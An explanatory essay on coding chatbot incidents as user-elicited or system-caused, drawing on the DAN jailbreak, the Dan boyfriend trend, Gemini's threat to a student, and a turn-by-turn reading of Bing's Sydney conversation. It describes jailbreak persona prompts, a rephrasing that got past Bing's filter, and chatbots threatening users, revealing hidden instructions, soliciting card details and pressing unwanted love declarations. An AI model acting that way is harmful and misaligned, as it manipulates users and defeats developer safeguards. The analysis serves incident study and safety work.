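# User-Elicited Personas and Unprompted Hostility in the Coding of Chatbot Incidents

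## How chatbots take on characters and what an incident record must decide

Developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to answer written messages in conversational language, as a polite, helpful assistant would, but the chatbots sometimes respond differently. Some users have deliberately caused this by telling ChatGPT to play DAN, a character that ignores the developer's rules. But in November 2024, a student in Michigan was asking Gemini for homework help on the problems of ageing adults when he received a message calling him a burden on society and telling him to die, as CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

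Both kinds of event can end up in a public database of AI incidents, where an editor or a classifying program has to record what caused them. Knowing how a chatbot produces a reply makes it less obvious that the user was the cause in the first story and the machine in the second.

### How a chat model produces a character

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a neural network developers have trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a sequence of n tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.

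A chatbot's model produces each reply by continuing a sequence of text, part of which the user writes. The sequence opens with the system prompt, instructions that whoever deploys the chatbot places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. The messages and replies follow in order. The model's own replies stay in the sequence, so a sullen reply becomes part of the text that the next reply continues. Shanahan and colleagues argue that, as the conversation grows, it can extend or overwrite the short description of the character in the system prompt.

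A chatbot's persona is the character its replies present, with its own name, tone, opinions and apparent feelings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Incident records need the broader sense because many of them concern a single outburst.

A model can draw on many personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes this to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text by all sorts of people and fictional characters. To do this well, it has to model how each of them would continue. In post-training, the developer rewards helpful and accurate replies and discourages others, which refines one character, the assistant persona, and makes it the default. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this explains a chatbot's behaviour, but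 it does explain why many strange replies seem familiar. The rejected lover and the machine that turns on humans to protect itself are stock characters in fiction, and a suitable conversation makes either of them a likely continuation.

Post-training does not remove these other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three openly available models that tracks how close a reply is to the default assistant. They concluded that training ties a model only loosely to that persona. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction. The "users" in these conversations were AI models, and none of the three models studied was among the most advanced. The figures are therefore evidence about how a model moves away from its default persona,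 not about how often commercial chatbots do so.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) puts the dependence into one expression. The expected strength of a persona p in a model's replies is

E_p(θ; c, x) = 𝔼_{y ∼ π_θ(·|x, c)} [ s_p(x, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's trained parameters, c for the instruction that sets the persona, x for the situation or question put to the model, y for a reply drawn from the model under those conditions, and s_p for a score of how strongly the reply expresses p. The score can be low under the default instruction and high when c asks for p outright. In a DAN conversation the user supplies both the request and the question. The developer supplies θ.

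A reply has at least two causes, the request and the model, and changing one while holding the other fixed measures how much the changed one contributed. *LLM Persona Unlearning* aims to change the model so that the persona is hard to bring out even on request. Lu and colleagues made a similar change while the model was running. They replayed users' messages word for word but kept the model's internal activity within its normal range, and the model responded more sensibly in conversations where it had originally fed a user's delusions or isolation. The user's words and the model had both helped cause the bad replies, so "the user caused it" and "the system caused it" can both be true of one message.

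Chance also affects what a chatbot says, because the software draws each token at random from the model's distribution. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object will name one at the end, but if the player regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A transcript containing a threat is likewise a single draw, and nobody can tell from it alone whether the same conversation would produce a threat half the time or once in a million times.

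### Requested personas, probing and unprompted hostility

User elicitation is anything a user writes that makes an out-of-character reply more likely, whether or not the user intends it. It varies in degree, and three conditions define the range.

A *requested persona* is a character that the user explicitly tells the chatbot to play. DAN is the best-known case. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the user's first message instructed the model to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the model gave unethical information in that role. Both are also jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. A requested persona doesn't have to be a jailbreak, since a user can ask a chatbot to talk like a pirate without breaking any rules.

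*Probing* is questioning that pushes a chatbot towards out-of-character replies without telling it to play a named character. A user might repeatedly ask what it feels, or complain that it is still hiding behind its training.

*Unprompted hostility* is abuse or threats that the user did not ask for in the visible conversation. The definition is limited to the visible conversation because a reader of a shared transcript cannot see the system prompt and may not see everything the user did. After the Gemini message appeared, some people on Reddit suspected a trick, and the student told CBS News that he had done nothing to incite it. Coders therefore need evidence to establish whether an incident involves a user-elicited persona or unprompted hostility.

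These are points on a scale, and real conversations fall between them. Lu and colleagues found three usual sources of persona drift, their term for a chatbot's movement away from its assistant persona: a single jailbreak, slow escalation by the user over a long exchange, and conversations whose content causes drift without anyone intending it. The last group includes conversations with people in emotional distress. These people have not requested a character or probed for one, but what they disclose shifts the model, so their case falls somewhere between probing and unprompted hostility. The scale orders conversations by how much the user's words contributed, not by what the user meant to do.

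A conversation can also move along the scale as it goes on. In the insider-trading example, a run of ordinary requests for explanations drew the model back towards its default persona, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts. A coder who reads only the first message will misjudge the later replies.

### What incident coding is for

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the press. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". An event can meet this definition before anyone has settled its cause. Coders consider the cause in the next step, incident coding, when they assign the event to fixed categories so that others can count it and compare it with similar events.

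According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the database was modeled on aviation, in the hope that steady reporting of failures would greatly improve safety. Its founding paper, McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), observed that safety researchers already worked from case studies but could not track incidents across the whole population. McGregor, Paeth and Lam later added a more practical use, collecting the inputs that have produced harm so that developers can test new systems against them. A record that omits or misdescribes what the user typed is nearly useless for that purpose.

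In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) distinguish classifying incidents by harm from classifying them by cause. Classified by harm, Gemini's threatening message to the student is toxic content regardless of who provoked it. Only a classification by cause can record the user's part, and the AI Incident Database's entry for the threat, *Incident 845*, lists the main cause simply as "AI".

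Large studies build on such judgements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) sorted 9,001 incidents, including the Gemini message, into 24 types of risk to compare them with what companies tell investors. Their codebook's first rule for borderline cases is to ask who drove the event. Deliberate harm by a person using AI goes under misuse, while a system that fails or misbehaves on its own goes under misinformation or system failure. Coders' mistakes about who drove an event therefore carry over into any total computed from these categories.

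If a coder wrongly attributes an incident to the user, the count of system faults comes out too low, the developer has less reason to look for one, and the next person with an ordinary question may get the same reply. The opposite error records hostility as spontaneous when the model was following a user's script. Engineers then search the default persona for a fault that lies in how the model handles role-play requests, and a product whose users enjoy provoking it looks worse than a rival with the same weaknesses whose users provoke it less. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes both kinds of misdirected repair in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools and stored memory. Operators may retrain a model when the fault was in its memory, or blame a user's instruction when the main cause was untrustworthy data from a tool.

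Experiments give some reason to think that what needs fixing depends on whether the behaviour was requested. Marks and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to answer innocent questions with insecure computer code. The models went on to express hostile wishes in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The experiments concern what a model learns in training, so applying them to a finished chatbot's replies requires a further inference. Still, a threat made on request and an unrequested threat to a student probably call for different repairs.

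Coders often lack the facts to tell the cases apart. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They therefore had annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", and slightly more than half of the labels in their first 41 incidents were "potential". They also recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, not counting anything the user did. A form that allows only one cause per incident will usually omit others.

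### Attribution, blame and liability

Attribution here means judging how far the system, the user or someone else caused an incident. Blame is a moral judgement that depends on what a person knew, intended or should have taken care to avoid. Liability is a legal finding that someone must answer for a harm, often by paying for it. If a distressed user confides in a chatbot and this leads it to depart from its intended behaviour, the user has helped cause the incident but deserves no blame.

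In law, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. But an event can have many but-for causes. The DAN persona required both the DAN prompt and a model that could and would play the part. Both are but-for causes under this test, which doesn't measure their relative weight.

People assign weights when asked to. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants short stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and had them rate the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. The user ordered the hacking in one version, while in another the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method.

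| Average rating in Carro and Lagnado | User, cause | AI, cause | User, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked only for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |

The two causal ratings add up to well over 100 in both versions, so participants did not treat causation as a fixed quantity to divide between the parties. An explicit order raised the user's causal rating and lowered the AI's, but only to 62, while the AI's blame fell much more. Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the theft would have been without each party, and found no significant difference between user and AI in the version with the explicit order. Participants still rated the user as the greater cause, so their causal ratings evidently reflected more than but-for dependence, perhaps a sense of who was in charge. Bank theft is very different from a chatbot's threats, and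 the study describes intuitions without endorsing them. Still, it suggests that coders who rely on intuition may let their judgments of blame affect a field meant for causes.

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Allmendinger and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI incidents. Under their codebook, coders record whether someone misused a system but do not judge whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, because that is a legal question.

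An incident record must decide how much a user's provocation should lower the attribution of an incident to the system, a question that recurs in all the cases below. Ignoring the provocation would treat a user who scripts a villain the same as a student asking for help with homework. But attributing the incident entirely to the user would overlook that a differently trained model might have refused the same script. Any position in between requires an estimate of how much the user's words raised the probability of the reply, which published transcripts seldom provide.

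## The DAN persona, which users asked ChatGPT to play

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", began as a prompt that users pasted into ChatGPT to make it play a character supposedly free of its rules. It appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a 22-year-old college student, identified only as Walker, who posted his prompt on Reddit that December. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of internet trends, credits a different Reddit user with the first guide, on 15 December. Both sources quote the same opening words, so one user probably copied the other. According to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), Walker spent about an hour and a half testing his version, which he meant to be neutral after seeing other people make deliberately "evil" ChatGPTs.

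Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked reliably. Others reworded it and numbered the new versions. According to Know Your Meme, DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December, DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 on 4 February. DAN 5.0 put much more pressure on the chatbot to stay in character, and it went viral. DAN 6.0 followed three days later. Users suspected that OpenAI was blocking each version in turn, and Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described something like an arms race. That is plausible, but OpenAI declined to comment to the Post or Vice. Some versions may have failed because of general changes, since OpenAI's chief technology officer had said in December that the company updated the model every week.

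Much of what DAN produced was silly. As DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination, said it wanted to become a real person and answered a simple sum with a swear word. Other replies were nastier, including advice on extracting teeth as painfully as possible, reported by The Washington Post. Vice found replies that listed words common in racist and homophobic arguments, called for replacing democracy with dictatorship and told a story about a secret society creating a virus to reduce the population. Many of these examples come from screenshots that users chose to post, so they show what DAN could produce but not how often.

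### What the user supplied and what the system supplied

The user supplied the character, its lack of rules and usually the topic. ChatGPT failed to decline and supplied the content of the answer. For example, ChatGPT would normally have avoided giving an opinion on Adolf Hitler, but in Walker's exchange, as DAN, it called its thoughts on him "complex and multifaceted" and described him as a product of his time. Walker had asked for an uninhibited answer but had not specified that view. The reply ended by echoing a phrase from his instructions, which showed how much they had shaped it.

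Sometimes the user asked for a violation as well as the persona. Getahun reports that DAN endorsed violence and discrimination after a user asked it to say something that would break OpenAI's guidelines. The request did not specify what ChatGPT should say.

ChatGPT could play DAN and still follow the rules DAN was supposed to ignore. In February 2023, a reporter for Vice got ChatGPT to play DAN, then told it to say the worst word DAN knew and to reveal a government secret. ChatGPT declined both times, adding "even as DAN". The user's instruction explains why a DAN reply has a different name and tone, but does not fully explain why it contains prohibited material, since the developer's training and filters also affect whether the chatbot breaks the rules.

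### One device in two incident records

The AI Incident Database's editors filed DAN under Incident 420, *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, which covers more than DAN. According to its description, users reported getting past ChatGPT's content and keyword filters by various methods, including invented personas and prompt injection (text meant to override a chatbot's instructions), and obtaining biased or harmful content. The incident is dated to the day of ChatGPT's release, and the Post's article is one of its 11 reports. The words "with Ease" in the title are a judgement about the system, because a safeguard that is easy to defeat is weak.

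By 2024 the name was also used in a TikTok trend in which users had chatbots play a boyfriend called Dan. Incident 677 in the AI Incident Database, *ChatGPT and Perplexity Reportedly Manipulated into Breaking Content Policies*, concerns this trend. Perplexity is an AI search company with its own chatbot.

| | Incident 420 | Incident 677 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident date | 30 November 2022 | 29 April 2024 |
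| Reports attached | 11 | 1 |
| Named as developer | OpenAI | OpenAI and Perplexity |
| Named as deployer | OpenAI | TikTok users, the journalist Julia Munslow, and the chatbots and models themselves |
| Named as harmed | OpenAI and ChatGPT users | Perplexity, OpenAI and the general public |

The first record lists users among the victims, while the second lists them among the deployers. The database's classifying program classified AI as the main cause of the first incident and a human as the main cause of the second. Yet in both, people assigned a chatbot a character to get replies it would not otherwise give.

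Users differed mostly in what they wanted from the persona. For *Dan's the man*, Zhang (2024) interviewed Chinese women who used Dan for company. Lisa, a 30-year-old computer science student, talked to him for at least half an hour a day and said that he gave her emotional support. Minrui Xie, 24, spent at least two hours a day with her Dan and had written 19 chapters of a love story with him. When Lisa tested the character by claiming to be 14, it stopped flirting. This is one user's account of one test but, like Vice's, it suggests that a safeguard could still work while ChatGPT played the persona.

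Incident 677 rests on a single report, The Wall Street Journal's *I Tricked ChatGPT Into Being My Boyfriend. He Got Spicy Real Fast* (2024), whose reporter tried the same idea on several chatbots. ChatGPT running the older GPT-3.5 model became sexually explicit. It displayed 24 content warnings over 13 conversations, but OpenAI never cut the reporter off. The newer GPT-4 stayed romantic, with some swearing. Perplexity's chatbot refused 14 of 20 attempts to make it break its rules and briefly gave in to the other six. Google's Gemini never broke its rules.

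The reporter pursued the same aim with each chatbot and got different outcomes. Her informal trial can't replace controlled experiments on persona prompts, partly because she did not send each chatbot the same series of messages. But the outcomes differed enough that it is hard to argue that the user's request alone determined them.

Her Dan also asked for her credit card information and claimed to know a hit man who could make problems disappear. She had requested a boyfriend and then a character free to be explicit, but her article mentions no request for either remark. A requested persona can therefore say things the user did not request, and a coder who labels the whole conversation "user-elicited" would miss these unrequested remarks.

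### Who is harmed when the reader asked for it

If someone asks for a foul-mouthed character and is the only person who reads the swearing, it's hard to identify a victim. The entry for Incident 420 lists OpenAI as one of the harmed parties, presumably because of damage to its reputation, but it is strange to group that with injury to a user.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also runs an incident monitor, which includes an entry on a persona similar to DAN. The OECD's *ChatGPT 'Diablo Mode' Bypasses AI Safety Filters, Produces Harmful Content* classifies the event as an incident, with consumers as the affected group. The entry's AI-generated reasoning is that harm had already occurred because ChatGPT was giving dangerous instructions, but the entry doesn't identify anyone who followed them. By that standard, almost any jailbreak that extracted dangerous advice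 would be an incident, and the number of incidents would partly measure how many people had tried to jailbreak a chatbot.

The argument for harm is stronger when the output can affect people outside the conversation. One report under Incident 420, from The Times, concerns developers who tricked ChatGPT into giving tips on building bombs and stealing cars. A bomb endangers people who did not ask the chatbot for anything. A user can also paste hateful lists and conspiracy stories into a forum, where readers have no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote them in character.

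Even a harmless persona can reach people who did not request it. Lisa introduced Dan to her 943,000 followers on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and by June 2024 the hashtag "Dan mode" had more than 40 million views there. Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese* reports that many of her followers did not realise at first that he was a chatbot. Neither article suggests that this hurt them, but the assumption of a single, consenting reader is false for some of the best-known DAN conversations.

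A persona can also harm the user who asked for it. A user who agreed to a flirtatious character has not thereby agreed to be asked for card details, and could lose money by providing them. Emotional dependence is harder to assess. Minrui Xie liked that Dan would always tell her what she wanted to hear. Some people would consider that a danger, but the women Zhang interviewed described comfort rather than harm.

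### DAN as fiction and as a defect report

Many DAN users treated the exercise as play. The creator of DAN 5.0 told Getahun that it was a fun task and a way to see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. Fortune (2023) quoted the founder of a website that collects jailbreaks, who compared a successful one to unlocking the next level of a video game. If DAN is the user's fiction, ChatGPT is performing a part the user wrote, and it would be a mistake to read DAN's lines as ChatGPT's own views.

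This works well for a rude answer to a sum or a professed wish to be a real person, but badly for instructions, which are just as usable when a fictional character recites them. Also, not everyone involved wanted fiction. Walker told The Washington Post that he wanted ChatGPT to be its "real self", and the creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he used the character to expose political bias in the chatbot.

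The DAN 6.0 author said the prompt was also meant to help programmers by showing them where ChatGPT failed. Seen this way, a successful DAN prompt is a defect report. Sean McGregor, who wrote the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, similarly told Getahun that jailbreaks help OpenAI patch holes in its filters. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Vice that safety measures developers add after training are inherently limited, because it is hard to stop a model trained on toxic text from reproducing it.

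In April 2023, OpenAI began paying outsiders for finding security flaws, but it excluded DAN by name. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quotes the company's explanation that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs" that it can fix directly. OpenAI still asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could improve the model.

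The company's later rules depend more openly on what the output could do. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) left jailbreaks out of a new public bounty for safety problems, giving rude language and easily found information as examples of results it would not reward. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that could get the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions. OpenAI clearly regards some jailbreaks as faults in its product, even though a user has to write the prompt. However, its payments are not a neutral test of what counts as a defect, since it has a commercial reason to treat embarrassing replies as trivial.

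The two readings are compatible because "fiction" describes what the user was doing and "defect" describes how the system performed. In early 2023 OpenAI's content policy prohibited hateful, violent and sexual output, so DAN's endorsement of violence was a safeguard failure whether or not the user was playing, though swearing in an answer to a sum hardly counts as one.

### Such personas on current models

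Developers have since trained models to resist this kind of prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models into helping with biological, violent or cyber harm. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates, even without the extra filters that protect the public product. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. The older models did worse, as expected, since the prompts were designed to defeat them. These results are only weak evidence of how models respond when asked to play a character who only swears or flirts.

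Newer models are not always more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reported a decline in jailbreak resistance from the previous Instant model, though OpenAI called the result directional rather than definitive. The model also did worse on difficult requests for prohibited sexual content, and OpenAI relied on a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. A Dan persona of the 2024 kind might therefore draw content from the model that the safeguard would block in the finished product.

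Other companies' systems vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system the institute had tested. It compared two systems released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the second, which required a new attack. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some other recent systems. Using one takes about as much effort as copying DAN from Reddit did, and that ease is evidence of a weakness in the system.

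## The New York Times conversation with Bing's chatbot, turn by turn

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February 2023. Microsoft had added the chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, to its search engine a week earlier, and only a small group of testers had access. Unlike DAN's users, who told ChatGPT which character to play, Roose did not assign the chatbot a character. It still produced one that said it wanted to be human, listed ways of doing damage and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

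Two days later the newspaper published Roose's article and the transcript. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, wrote that the chatbot declared its love "out of nowhere", which the transcript only partly supports. McGregor (2023) reprinted the transcript with commentary in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog. He also listed the system prompt's hidden instructions, but warned that the list might not match what Microsoft had written because it came from the chatbot.

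The transcript contains 61 messages from Roose. By his account it is complete except for some annotations with links, though a filter removed three of the chatbot's replies as he watched and he could only summarise them. This is enough to check, message by message, what he asked for and how the chatbot replied.

### The codename and the shadow self

Roose began by asking who he was talking to and what the chatbot's internal codename was. It declined to tell him. When he guessed "Sydney", it replied "How did you know that?", which confirmed the name despite instructions in its system prompt not to disclose it. It also refused to show him its rules. The name and the rules were already online, so he had learned almost nothing new.

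Roose then asked whether the chatbot wanted to change any of its rules, what ability it wished for, whether it was anxious and what stressed it. Its first answers were bland. It said that it trusted the Bing team and was usually calm, but also that it would like to see images and that abusive requests made it sad and angry. Roose suggested that the people making those requests might only be testing it. The chatbot went well beyond his remark in its reply and ended by explaining how he could make it his "friend and partner and ally".

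In his 15th message, Roose introduced the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It summarised Jung from a web search and said it doubted that it had anything to repress. It then said its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated both wishes, asked it to tap into that feeling and told it to be "as unfiltered as possible". In its next reply, the chatbot said it was tired of being a chat mode and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

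It is hard to say whether Roose or the chatbot introduced some of these ideas. Roose first raised the wish to change the rules in his seventh message, and the chatbot denied having it. In its reply about Jung, the chatbot mentioned the wish as a possibility. Roose pursued it, and in the next reply the chatbot, speaking as its shadow self, said it wanted to break its rules and make its own.

That reply began with a disclaimer that this was an experiment and not the real chatbot. Roose praised the chatbot's honesty, told it to keep going and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer. This comes close to requesting a persona. Roose was asking about a supposed hidden side of the chatbot rather than assigning it a named part, so calling this a DAN prompt would go too far, though a coder could reasonably disagree.

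### The deleted answers and the request to stop

Roose next asked what destructive act might appeal to the shadow self. The chatbot began a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. Then the message vanished and a stock refusal replaced it. He asked twice to see the deleted answer. The chatbot refused both times, and the second time it asked to talk about something else.

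In his 24th message, Roose rephrased the question, saying that the scenario was purely hypothetical and that answering would not break any rules. The chatbot listed six kinds of destructive act, from wiping Bing's databases to manipulating users into doing illegal or dangerous things, and the filter did not remove the list. The message was in effect a mild and courteous jailbreak, because Roose wrote it to get an answer that a safeguard had just removed. The filter also failed, since it had caught much the same material a few minutes earlier.

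Roose then asked for something darker and more extreme. According to his summary, the reply mentioned making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before the filter deleted it. When he asked why it had stopped, the chatbot said it felt uncomfortable and wanted to change the topic from its shadow self. Roose acknowledged this and asked it, "as a friend", to continue. It called him pushy and manipulative. When he asked it to stay in the conversation, it told him to leave it alone.

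The chatbot gave that last reply after it had asked Roose several times to drop the subject and he had not agreed. A screenshot of the reply alone might look like unprompted hostility because it would leave out those requests. Roose's apology and offer of friendship ended the hostility at once.

McGregor suggests a reason for the chatbot's reluctance. If Microsoft's software left the filter's stock refusals in the conversation, the model would have treated them as its own words and produced more refusals. As Roose kept writing, those refusals made up a smaller share of the text. This is a guess about software that McGregor could not inspect, but it fits the order of events. If it is right, one of Microsoft's safeguards contributed to the chatbot's persona.

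### From the engineers' names to a secret

After the reconciliation, Roose proposed a lighter topic and asked about the people who built the chatbot. It invented three, called Alice, Bob and Carol, with surnames and funny stories. He pointed out that the companies' websites did not list them, and it answered that the engineers had given it false names for security reasons. Roose called this unfair and asked the chatbot how it felt. It repeated his complaint almost word for word and added that the engineers seemed to be using it and lying to it.

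*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm what users tell them, notes that in this exchange Roose, deliberately or not, played a human talking to a sentient AI with a past and emotions. He then suggested that the engineers feared the chatbot would become too powerful and betray them. The chatbot agreed and elaborated. A reader who saw only the chatbot's side might think that it, rather than Roose, had raised the subject of betrayal.

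Roose asked what the chatbot could do without its rules, then how it would hack into any system on the internet. The filter deleted its answer to the second question. When he asked for a version that broke no rules, the chatbot said only that hacking was a hypothetical possibility. It ended with three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

In his 42nd message, Roose told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot called him one of its favourite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret. Roose agreed and asked for something it had never told anyone. The chatbot built up the suspense for one more reply, and Roose told it to go ahead. It then said that it was not Bing but Sydney, and that it was in love with him.

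The two parts of the secret, the chatbot's name and its declaration of love, probably have different sources. The system prompt contained the name and an instruction to hide it, and Roose had already guessed the name, so revealing it was an obvious way to continue. The list of hidden instructions does not mention love. Roose had offered friendship and said he liked the chatbot, so "out of nowhere" is a little too strong, but he had not asked for romance.

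### The declaration of love and the attempts to change the subject

Roose sent 17 more messages. At first he kept the subject going by asking why the chatbot loved him, whether it said this to many people and whether it had an ulterior motive. He also said that he did not believe it, found the declaration weird and suspected the chatbot of trying to manipulate him. He first tried to change the subject in his 50th message.

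| Roose's message | Subject he proposed | What the reply contained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The chatbot's new role in a search engine | Hatred of the role and love for him |
| 52 | Anything else, because he was uncomfortable | An apology, then a wish to talk about love |
| 56 | Films | A wish to watch romantic films with him |
| 57 | Its favourite science-fiction film | A dislike of such films, because they were not about the two of them |
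| 58 | Programming languages | Python, C++ and Java, then "the language of love" |
| 59 | Buying a rake, in search mode | Advice on rakes |

He tried to change the subject five times, or six if the science-fiction question counts separately from the one about films, and only the last attempt worked. Between attempts he told the chatbot that it did not know his name, that he was married, that he was happily married and that he did not love it. It replied that he and his spouse did not love each other and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. All 14 of its replies between its declaration of love and his request about the rake returned to its feelings for him.

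The rake advice covered handles, tines and types of grass, and didn't mention love. When Roose thanked the chatbot, it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He answered no, "but i get the feeling you do", and it replied that it wanted to love him and be loved. Roose presents this reply as a refusal to give up, but his message had invited the chatbot to change the subject, so the reply is weaker evidence of persistence than his five failed attempts to steer it away from love.

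The success of the rake request suggests that the assistant persona had been available throughout. In the insider-trading conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, ordinary requests for explanations also brought the model back to its assistant persona. When Roose changed the subject to films or programming, he was still asking the chatbot about its tastes and abilities, whereas the shopping question called for the kind of answer a search engine gives. One success is weak evidence, though, and Roose had also asked for search mode by name.

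Roose could have closed the window, but he writes that he stayed to see whether the chatbot could return to its normal manner. His choice to stay matters for judging how badly the conversation harmed him, but his objections still do not count as requests.

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to put a number on each of his messages. It estimates a message's complexity as

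CCᵢ ≈ −log p_L(uᵢ | hᵢ₋₁),

where uᵢ is Roose's message at turn i, hᵢ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point, and p_L is the probability that another language model, LLaMA-2, assigns to the message. The less predictable the message, the higher the score. With logarithms to base 2, a message with a probability of one in eight scores 3. Scores rose when Roose suggested that people were testing the chatbot, and again around its declarations of love.

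The measure captures how hard a user's message was to predict from the conversation so far, not how much it provoked the chatbot. Roose's request for a rake must have been very hard to predict after all that talk of love, and it provoked nothing. His reply "yes! please tell me" was almost inevitable after the chatbot's build-up, and the declaration came straight after it. Attribution requires comparing the probability of the chatbot's reply with and without the user's message.

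### Does improvised comedy explain the second half?

McGregor compares chatbots to improvising comedians, who follow the "Yes. And..." rule of accepting whatever premise a partner introduces and adding to it. The first premise comes from the system prompt, and the user supplies more. To show that the conversation can outweigh an instruction, he told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", then typed the opening of the old musical joke that ends with those words, and ChatGPT completed it.

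This explains the first 44 messages well. Roose introduced a shadow self, a hypothetical scenario and frightened engineers, and the chatbot adopted each and added detail. McGregor says Microsoft created Sydney and Roose turned it into "Sydney noir". He thinks each of Roose's messages was innocent enough, but that together they made darker and darker replies the natural way to continue.

He says much less about the chatbot's declarations of love, only that conversations of this type are common on the internet and that the earlier exchanges had primed the model to get stuck in one. But Roose was now introducing premises that the chatbot rejected. When Roose said he was happily married, the chatbot denied it, whereas a comedian should accept such a premise from a scene partner.

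The chatbot did accept Roose's wording. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), which applies linguistic anthropology to language models, calls this stretch "Act 2" and examines how the chatbot reused Roose's phrases to argue against him. When he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered that it wanted to "love-learn" him. It also replied that the situation was pretty normal after he said it was pretty weird. The paper treats this as competent arguing, since people in a quarrel often repeat each other's words with a new meaning.

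McGregor's reading can still hold if the premise is the whole scene, in which a persistent suitor treats each objection from a reluctant listener as a cue for another declaration. But the chatbot introduced that scene, so its "yes, and" was mostly a response to its own text. The form of the replies supports this, since all 13 from the 46th message to the 58th ended with the same three questions about belief, trust and liking. Each repetition would have made the next more likely. Roose's objections probably helped a little, because they also kept love in the conversation.

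The chatbot's persistence may also have come from earlier in the conversation, when it asked to change the topic and Roose pressed on. The roles were reversed in the second half, and a model that continues patterns might have repeated this one. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, Roose contributed more to the persistence than his later messages suggest.

The comparison better explains why the chatbot kept declaring its love than why it started. McGregor writes that a chatbot always selects the most likely next output, but chatbots normally choose their outputs with some randomness. The first declaration may therefore have been a fairly improbable output, after which the conversation was hard to steer away from love. Someone with access to the system could have tested this by rerunning the conversation many times from the 44th message.

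McGregor also claims that hidden rules, earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every reply in the transcript. That is probably true, but almost any reply would fit one of the three, so the claim does not settle attribution. He does not use Roose's influence to excuse Microsoft, and he advises readers to treat a system's output as intended by whoever is responsible for moderating it.

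### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn limit

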